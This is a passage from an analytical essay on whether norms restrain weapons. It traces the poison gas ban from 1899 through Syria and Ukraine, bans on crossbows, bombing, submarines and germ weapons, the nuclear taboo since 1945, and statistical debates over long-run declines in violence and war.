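In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue that the ban on gas owes a lot to chance. In 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. It applied only in wars among its signatories. The norm came before the weapon, the reverse of the order Ogburn expected.

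The ban on gas failed its first test in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Germany argued that this was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Its enemies soon used gas too. By a common estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of military deaths, and injured about a million more.

After the war, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armed forces' gas departments wanted to survive, so both spread exaggerated accounts of what gas would do next time. This backfired by increasing support for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended restricting gas only as much as high explosives, by forbidding its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete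 ban on first use instead. Other delegates agreed partly because they thought they were only repeating the promise of 1899. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, though not their possession.

In the 1930s and the Second World War, the ban on gas protected only enemies who could retaliate with it. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Some people feared that gas would now be normal in any war. But Britain and Germany promised not to use it first against each other, and neither used it on the battlefield in the Second World War. Japan used it in China, and the Nazis murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, with gas in extermination camps.

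### Why armies held back

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation contributed to the restraint between Britain and Germany, but they point out that the United States also did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have threatened to reply in kind. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, notes that the Allies found it acceptable to burn these soldiers alive with flamethrowers, while some people considered it illegitimate to gas them. Fear of retaliation also doesn't explain why governments dreaded gas more than firebombing, since their enemies could retaliate with either.

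But American restraint might not have lasted. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines a proposal by General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, to use chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan argues that people become more willing to break a weapons taboo when it conflicts with another norm. For instance, a general may feel obliged to use whatever weapons will bring the most of his soldiers home. Japan surrendered that August, so we don't know what the United States would have done in a longer war.

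Armies may also have held back because gas was not very useful. It drifts with the wind, and soldiers can protect themselves against it better than against most modern weapons. But military experts never agreed that it was useless, and a British review in 1939 expected chemical troops to play a larger part than they had in the First World War. Lack of preparation also mattered. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began. Its early victories with ordinary weapons and a shortage of raw materials then gave it less reason to catch up.

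Legro's main explanation is military culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. He compares gas with two other practices that governments had condemned between the wars, bombing civilians and sinking merchant ships without warning. Armed forces thought all three were useful, and governments wanted to avoid all three at the start of the war, but only the restraint on gas lasted. The German army wanted to move fast, and gas would have slowed it down. British officers remembered gas as something that complicated the battlefield and let civilian chemists interfere.

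Each side's response to accidents supports Legro. In 1939, Polish defenders of a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, many from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover up the disaster. But when German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940 and killed four people, Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. Since the First World War, the Royal Air Force had taught its officers that bombing the enemy's homeland was the way to win.

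Price and Tannenwald would reply that armies neglected gas partly because of the legal and moral opposition to it, so military culture may be one way the norm worked. But submarines and bombers faced similar opposition, and the German navy's submarine force and the Royal Air Force still built their plans around them. Legro's comparison is good evidence that condemnation was not enough, but it covers too few countries and weapons to show how much condemnation contributed.

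### From Halabja to the last declared stockpile

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents on a large scale in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed thousands of people. Iraq admitted using chemical weapons only in the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend itself.

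Price and Tannenwald compare Iraq's use of gas against Iran with the debate of the 1920s, when the American senator David Reed argued against the Geneva Protocol by saying it was kinder to blind an enemy with gas for an hour than to stab him or riddle him with shrapnel. Iraq did not claim that gas was humane, which they take as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. But Iraq faced few consequences for breaking it, because the United States favoured Iraq in the war and did little to punish it.

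The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, bans possession as well as use. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Destroying a weapon is a stronger sign of restraint than leaving it unused, because the owner can't easily reverse the decision. The two largest owners, the United States and Russia, could give up their chemical weapons because they still had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces.

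### Syria, poisonings and Ukraine

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. The attack had killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. An international operation destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared, but the declaration was incomplete. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that by January 2026 OPCW investigators had named the perpetrators of seven chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas.

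President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026). That August, the new government destroyed 42 empty bomb casings under OPCW supervision. Nineteen questions about Syria's original declaration remained open.

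Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack on Ghouta had strengthened the norm, because both sides in the war denied using gas and the outcry led Syria to join the Convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* is more sceptical, noting that the threatened air strikes never came and that few of those responsible seemed likely to face trial. The United States did bomb Syrian targets after later gas attacks, in 2017 and 2018. In October 2026, Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reported that 18 suspects were in custody, but the Syrian authorities could hold them only because Assad had lost the war. People still judged the attacks by the norm, but it had not prevented them.

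States have also used chemical weapons for secret assassinations. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government accuses Russian operatives of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The government also lists the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020 and says that another toxin, epibatidine, very probably killed him in 2024. Russia denies responsibility.

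In Ukraine, the dispute is mainly about CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, and it confirmed CS in further samples twice in 2025. In November 2026, Ukraine reported to OPCW members that Russia had carried out more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022. According to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 34 countries and the European Union told Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, which the OPCW had not yet done. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using banned munitions itself.

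Western intelligence agencies say that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. American troops used CS, a tear gas, in a similar way in Vietnam, a war that Price and Tannenwald count as a case of restraint. Whether the norm against chemical weapons held in Vietnam depends on whether tear gas counts as one.

In its statement, Britain said the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the Convention. The inspectorate is also short of money. In November 2026 its director-general said members had not paid about a quarter of that year's budget and that she had asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

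### Germ weapons

Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol and banned the development and possession of germ weapons, but it provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

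Soviet secrecy is weaker evidence of a norm than Syria's denials, because the Soviet Union had another reason to hide its germ weapons programme. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969 and might have started again if it had known about the Soviet ones. The Soviet Union is not known to have used germ weapons in war after 1972, but this may not have required much restraint, because germs act slowly and some can spread back to the side that released them.

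### Crossbows, balloons and submarines

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Like the gas declaration of 1899, the ban did not protect outsiders. Christian rulers went on hiring crossbowmen for centuries. Richard I of England employed many of them and died of a crossbow wound in 1199.

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, Germany, France and several other powers did not sign it. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. By 1945, British and American bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan.

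In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price says that people got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. This describes the difference more than it explains it. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had few other ways to strike Germany, and its air force was eager to try bombing. A treaty banned the indiscriminate bombing of cities in 1977, and the American-led coalition tried hard to avoid killing civilians when it bombed Iraq in 1991. Guided bombs had by then made such restraint easier. But Russian forces bombed and shelled much of Grozny into ruins in the winter of 1999–2000.

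The rules on submarines required a larger sacrifice, because following them could expose a submarine to aircraft and other ships. A 1930 treaty, which the major powers reaffirmed in 1936, barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first making sure that the people on board were safe. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against Hitler's orders, and 112 people died. Legro blames the aggressive training of German crews. By October, Germany was largely ignoring the rules when attacking British ships, and Britain did the same with German ships from the spring of 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within a day of Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but they did not count this towards his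 sentence because the British and American navies had done much the same.

### How long the norms took

| Weapon or practice | First ban | First mass use | When a norm mostly held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows | 1139 | Before the ban | Never |
| Poison gas | 1899 | 1915 | From 1939, between major powers in Europe |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | 1930 | 1915 | Never in a major naval war |
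| Bombing cities | 1899, from balloons | 1940 | Partly, from about 1991 |
| Germ weapons | 1925 | About 1940 | After 1945 for use, but not before 1992 for possession |

The lag for gas was 24 years if a working norm means that major powers can fight each other without using gas. If it means that no state uses gas on anyone, the lag has already lasted more than a century. The lag for bombing cities was about 50 years, and even then the norm only partly worked.

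As with the early car crashes, enough people survived these failures to learn from them. After the First World War, for example, they had time to negotiate the Geneva Protocol.

The bans failed on weapons that were central to winning, such as bombers and submarines, and did better on gas and germs, which armies could more easily do without. This supports the suspicion that bans hold mainly on weapons of little use, although nuclear weapons fit that pattern less well. Gas is most useful against people who have no masks and can't retaliate, and its use in Ethiopia, China, Halabja and Ghouta suggests that states are readiest to use it against such people. The best counterexample is the Pacific war, where the United States didn't use gas against Japanese troops in caves. But that restraint lasted less than four years, and by the end the head of the army wanted to abandon it.

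## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to explain if norms of restraint hold only for weapons of little use. They are the most destructive weapons ever made, and none of the nine states that own them has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Yet nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though nuclear-armed states have since fought many wars and lost some of them.

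In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that we can't explain the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 without a *nuclear taboo*, a widely shared belief that it is wrong to use them first. She argues that without the taboo, some government would probably have used them during the Cold War, but she doesn't claim that it explains most of the restraint.

### How the taboo grew

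There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, and most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of this kind of bombing. Those who knew about it generally assumed they would use it as soon as it was ready. About 85% of Americans approved of its use afterwards.

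Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, explains that after the war people could have treated atomic bombing like ordinary bombing, which people had come to accept, or like poison gas, which armies had mostly left unused. American officials worried about the comparison with gas and played down reports of radiation sickness from Japan. But President Truman put the bombs under civilian control because he did not regard them as ordinary weapons, and in 1948 a United Nations commission classed them with chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction".

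Much of the pressure against using nuclear weapons came from people who had none. In 1950 some 500 million people signed a petition to ban them, which communists had organised partly to weaken the United States. Protests spread after 1954, when American hydrogen bomb tests made people afraid of fallout. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spent years trying to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were like any others, but by 1958 he and President Eisenhower had accepted that the effort had failed. Tannenwald thinks the taboo had largely prevailed by about 1960. Over the next two decades, governments built parts of it into treaties and formal promises.

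The norm against using nuclear weapons took about fifteen years to develop, and its history counts against the idea that norms spread together with know-how. Scientists and spies passed on the weapon designs, while protesters, churches and governments without nuclear weapons spread the norm, mostly against the wishes of the American government.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Tannenwald looks for the taboo in wars where the enemy could not retaliate in kind.

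In late 1950, Chinese troops threatened to defeat the American-led forces in Korea. The American military chiefs had practical reasons not to use atomic bombs. They had too few to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make enemies less afraid of the bombs. Diplomats added that the world would condemn an atomic attack even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs, and that many people would see it as racist. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

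Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, wanted to get rid of the taboo. He and Dulles complained about the "tabu" in private meetings, and Dulles said that world opinion made it impossible to use the bomb at that time. These remarks are good evidence that the norm existed, because both men disliked it and had no reason to invent it in front of their own advisers.

The Korean War is weaker evidence that the norm would have held. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if peace talks failed. One general said American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions, which would have broken the norm against gas as well. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald concedes that the United States avoided using the bomb partly because China happened to settle when it did.

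In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He said that fear of nuclear retaliation had little to do with the decision, though officials worried about drawing China into the war. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately advised two presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, even though official policy was to threaten first use.

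In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel ordinary projectiles, so the target would suffer no nuclear effects. In one version the explosion would even take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Their objection was plainly not to the damage, though they may have feared that the rest of the world would not distinguish these weapons from other nuclear weapons.

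President Nixon seems to have had no such objection. In 1969 his advisers prepared a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war. He followed the norm without holding the value, like the hunter who shares his meat only because he fears gossip. A president who expected less outrage, or who could have kept the attack secret, might have gone ahead.

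By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell told him not to even think about them. But the United States expected to win without them, and Powell wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single Iraqi division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

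The coalition also destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, and many civilians later died of disease and lack of clean water. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo can make such destruction seem more acceptable because it isn't nuclear. A norm can therefore stop people from using one weapon without stopping them from doing comparable harm with others.

### Other explanations

Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. It explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when each could destroy much of the other. It doesn't explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, or why Argentina dared to seize the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Argentina's leaders presumably didn't expect Britain to use nuclear weapons against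 them.

Another possible explanation is that nuclear weapons would have been of little military use in these wars. Tannenwald replies that the taboo itself influenced military judgements. In Korea, officers who favoured using the bomb tended to see suitable targets, and those who opposed it tended not to. American forces were also badly prepared for atomic warfare on the battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for it. But military judgements can also influence moral ones, because someone who doubts that a weapon will work may find it easier to call it immoral.

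In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that nuclear states follow a tradition of non-use, something between a taboo and pure self-interest, because using the weapons would be catastrophic and would ruin the user's reputation. He considers "taboo" too strong a word because people don't normally make detailed plans to break a taboo, and nuclear states have plans to use their weapons.

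Paul's account, which emphasizes reputation, fits Nixon, while Tannenwald's, which emphasizes moral belief, fits McNamara. The two accounts differ more in what they imply about the future than in how they explain the past. Suppose a government could destroy an isolated bunker with a small, accurate nuclear weapon that killed no civilians. This might damage the government's reputation less than other nuclear attacks would, so a tradition based mainly on reputation would be less likely to prevent it, but a leader who believed that any nuclear attack was wrong would still refuse.

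### What the public would approve

If people think nuclear attacks are wrong in themselves, their opinion shouldn't depend much on how well an attack would work. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this in a survey of Americans, who read about a terrorist group with a nuclear weapons laboratory and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45%, about half did. Most people who opposed the nuclear strike seemed mainly afraid that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. This fits Paul's view better than Tannenwald's.

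Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario closer to that of 1945. Participants read a mock news story in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the number killed at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States could fight on, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60% approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that almost as many approved when it would kill two million.

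Some people in other countries share this attitude. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India about attacks on targets without nuclear weapons, varying which country attacked. He reports in Lawfare that 37% to 54% of participants supported the attacks, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner attacked than when their own government did. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) also found considerable support in Britain, France and Israel for nuclear strikes.

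Critics doubt that such surveys can show how people would react in a real war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes, so they based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly notes that the Iran scenario left out the views of top U.S. generals, many of whom would probably have objected and could have changed people's minds.

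Others say we should look for the taboo among presidents and their advisers, who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, rather than among the public. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) points out that hardly anyone in Washington had seriously proposed a nuclear attack on Iran, whereas some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier.

This reply defends only part of Tannenwald's thesis. McNamara's convictions did not depend on polls, but by Tannenwald's own account Eisenhower and Nixon held back largely because they expected a public outcry. If the surveys are right, a future president without McNamara's convictions may expect a much weaker outcry, at least at home and if the attack seemed likely to save American soldiers.

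### Threats and treaties since 2022

Tannenwald's detailed cases all concern the United States, and she acknowledges that the taboo might be weaker in countries where leaders have less to fear from public opinion. Russia's war in Ukraine tests this possibility. When Vladimir Putin invaded in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and he soon put Russia's nuclear forces on a higher alert. That September, as his army was losing ground, he threatened to use every available means and said he was not bluffing. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

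Russia did not carry out these threats, even after Ukrainian troops entered its Kursk region in 2024. In November 2022 the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared that it was "inadmissible" to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Russia needed Chinese and Indian trade, so their disapproval may have had some influence. But the United States had also warned of catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear strike might not have won the war. It is therefore unclear how much the taboo restrained Russia, as opposed to deterrence or the limited military value of a strike. The threats may still have had an effect, because Western governments delayed sending some weapons to Ukraine partly out of fear of escalation.

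Governments have dismantled much of the arms control that Tannenwald says strengthened the taboo. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to respect them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Trump said that day that he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

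The norm against nuclear testing is also under pressure. Russia withdrew its ratification of the global test ban treaty in 2023, and the United States has never ratified it. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. As of the end of 2025, the last known nuclear test explosion was North Korea's in September 2017.

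The world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, which still own nearly 90 percent of the total. China had about 600 and has been expanding its arsenal quickly.

### How much was luck?

Eighty-one years without nuclear use sounds like strong evidence that the world has the danger under control. We can check how strong it is by supposing that the chance of use, p, is the same every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without any is then

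(1 − p)⁸¹

which equals 5% when p is about 3.6%. (A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7%.) At the usual 95% level of confidence, the record rules out only yearly risks higher than this.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The record of non-use since 1945 is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk of use is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure.

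The risk of nuclear war also varied greatly over time. President Kennedy later put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If it was one in three and war would have become nuclear, there was still a two in three chance that the crisis would end without nuclear use, so the record of non-use is compatible with a high risk in 1962.

Some of the near-misses are well documented. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983 a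 Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

The nuclear taboo gives little protection against false alarms. It forbids *first* use, and an officer who believes enemy missiles are coming thinks the other side has already broken it. These incidents show that peace sometimes depended on people's judgement under pressure rather than on a norm. They don't prove that war was close, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

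Counting peaceful years also has the same flaw as surveying only the societies that survived, since an all-out nuclear war might leave nobody alive to do the counting. People disagree about how much this should reduce our confidence, because safer worlds are also more likely to have historians in them. The problem hardly affects limited wars, since historians would still have been around to record it if the United States had dropped a few atomic bombs on Korea or Vietnam.

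Limited wars therefore provide the best evidence that the norm was enough to prevent nuclear use. In Vietnam, American leaders had usable weapons, strong reasons to want to win and little fear of nuclear retaliation, and the records show that either their own beliefs or other people's held them back. The evidence from Korea is much weaker because the norm was still new and the truce came at a fortunate time. The absence of a war between the superpowers is little evidence of the norm's effect, since deterrence would also explain it and luck probably played a part.

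The norm against poison gas recovered after it failed in 1915, but an all-out nuclear war might leave no chance to recover. A norm against nuclear weapons that works most of the time would therefore not be enough.

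## Counts of violence over the long run

Whether norms have restrained people's growing power to kill depends on how people have used all their weapons, not just nuclear ones, which states have not used in war since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over thousands of years and that we may be living in the most peaceful era in our species' history. If he is right, people killed each other less while their weapons became far deadlier, which would be strong evidence for sufficiency.

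Pinker's case rests on several declines in violence, any one of which could be real even if the others were not. He argues that people in societies without a state were much more likely to die in war than people in states are, that murder in Europe fell steeply after the Middle Ages, and that wars have become rarer and less deadly since 1945.

### War before states

Pinker collected figures from 21 archaeological sites, where on average about 15% of the dead had died violently. He estimated that war, genocide and man-made famine caused about 3% of deaths worldwide in the twentieth century. He also calculated that 27 recent stateless societies lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 to war each year. Germany, which fought and lost two world wars, averaged 144 over the twentieth century.

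He built on earlier surveys. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley had found that a larger share of men died in war in societies without a state, as Kissel recounts in *War, what is it good for?* The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) estimated that war caused about 14% of deaths among hunter-gatherers, both at archaeological sites and in societies that anthropologists had visited.

These averages depend heavily on which sites and societies a researcher includes. An arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on the skeleton, so archaeologists miss some violent deaths. But they are more likely to find and publish evidence of a massacre than of a village where people died one at a time. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, for example, attackers killed nearly 500 villagers in the fourteenth century, and Pinker's list gives the site a violent death rate of 60%. The villagers were also farmers, so the site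 is weak evidence about the hunter-gatherers who lived before farming.

The anthropologist Douglas Fry objected to some of the figures for recent societies too. He pointed out that the supposed war deaths among the Aché of Paraguay were killings by Paraguayan frontiersmen. Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that more than half involved a lone killer. They classed most of the killings as murders and a minority as war. This weakens Pinker's claim about war more than his claim about violence, because murders still count as violent deaths.

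Gómez and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, used a larger collection of sites and estimated that about 2% of deaths in prehistoric bands and tribes were violent. We can be confident that some small societies were extremely violent, but the estimates are too far apart for us to know how violent the average one was.

### Deaths per head and total deaths

Even a reliable rate can be hard to interpret. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues compare a society of 300 people that has 100 fighters with a state of 10 million that has an army of 50,000. A third of the small society fights, compared with 0.5% of the state, but the state's people are not necessarily more peaceful. The small society can call on nearly every able-bodied man for a few days, while the state would have to arm, feed and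 house more than three million soldiers to match that share.

The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) found that larger populations lose a smaller share of their members to war each year. According to Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, they compared 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. Oka and colleagues estimated a formula for countries in the world wars:

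deaths = 0.29 × (population)^0.82

By this formula, a country of one million people would lose about 24,000, or 2.4% of its population, and a country of 100 million would lose about 1.05 million, or 1.1%. The larger country's death rate is less than half as high, but over forty times as many people die, so the rate can fall even as massacres become much larger.

The same researchers found that larger forces lost a larger share of their fighters. Their formula gives about 9 deaths in a force of 100 (9%) but nearly 32,000 in a force of 100,000 (32%). On these figures, a soldier in a modern war is in more danger than a warrior in a raid, and the civilians at home bring down the death rate for the whole population.

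Population size probably doesn't explain everything. The exponent of 0.82 has a margin of error from 0.61 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value at which larger countries would lose the same share of their people as smaller ones. Oka and colleagues also found that when they analysed small societies and states separately, the share of people who fight barely fell with population in either group. Much of the overall fall is therefore a difference between small societies and states, which is consistent with Pinker's view that states matter.

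Pinker replied to Falk and Hildebolt that life was far more dangerous for the average person in a society without a state. Deaths per head are the right measure for someone choosing which society to be born into. They are less useful for judging whether norms kept new powers in check, because a weapon that kills a million people does the same harm however many others are alive at the time.

Dividing by world population also makes wars look less severe whenever population grows. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that this adjustment assumes a war in Yemen should kill more people if Canada's population doubles. He finds little evidence that the size or number of wars rises in proportion to population.

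### Could the long peace be luck?

Yearly battle deaths worldwide fell by more than 90% between the late 1940s and about 2011, according to analysts cited in *Apparent decline of war*. Historians call the absence of war between the major powers since 1945 the "long peace". Statisticians disagree about whether this peace reflects a lasting change, because wars vary so much in size that a peaceful period can easily arise by chance.

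The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a *power law*, in which small events are common and enormous ones are rare, but not nearly as rare as we would expect. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the chance of a war of size x is proportional to x^−1.53, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of only about 3.4 each time the size goes up tenfold. Out of 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, we would expect about 30 to kill at least 100,000, about 9 to kill at least a million, and 2 or 3 to kill at least ten million.

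Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. Clauset illustrates it by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law but had the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order would see thousands of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

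Richardson also proposed that the chance of a new war is the same every year. Clauset found that the record fits this too, with a new war starting every 1.91 years on average. He then simulated many alternative histories in which nothing about war changes, keeping the real starting dates but giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter.

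| Period | Large wars that began | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

In the simulations, 62% of histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, so the long peace of the last period is not unusual by this test.

The result depends partly on letting the peaceful stretch fall anywhere in the simulated history. In the real record, a large war began every 7.5 years on average, so we would expect 8 or 9 in 64 years. If large wars begin at random, the chance of five or fewer in one *particular* stretch of 64 years is about 15%. Someone with independent reasons to think 1945 was a turning point, such as the founding of the United Nations, could fairly prefer this lower figure, but it is still too high to rule out luck.

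Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, also estimated how long the peace would have to last to count as a change in trend. He assumed that a large war would continue to begin every 12.8 years and calculated when 95% of simulated histories would have more large wars than that rate produces. This would take another 100 to 140 years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

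This does not show that efforts to prevent war have failed, because large wars are so rare that a real improvement could go undetected for a century. Clauset accepts that the danger may have changed since 1945, but thinks the change can't have been dramatic. If the danger hasn't changed at all, his model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within any hundred years.

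Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the year 1. They found an average gap of 93 years between conflicts that killed at least five million people. If such conflicts arrive at random, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. When they scaled up the deaths in earlier wars to match today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years, which lowers that chance to about 18%. How lucky we seem to have been therefore also depends on whether we count total deaths or deaths per head.

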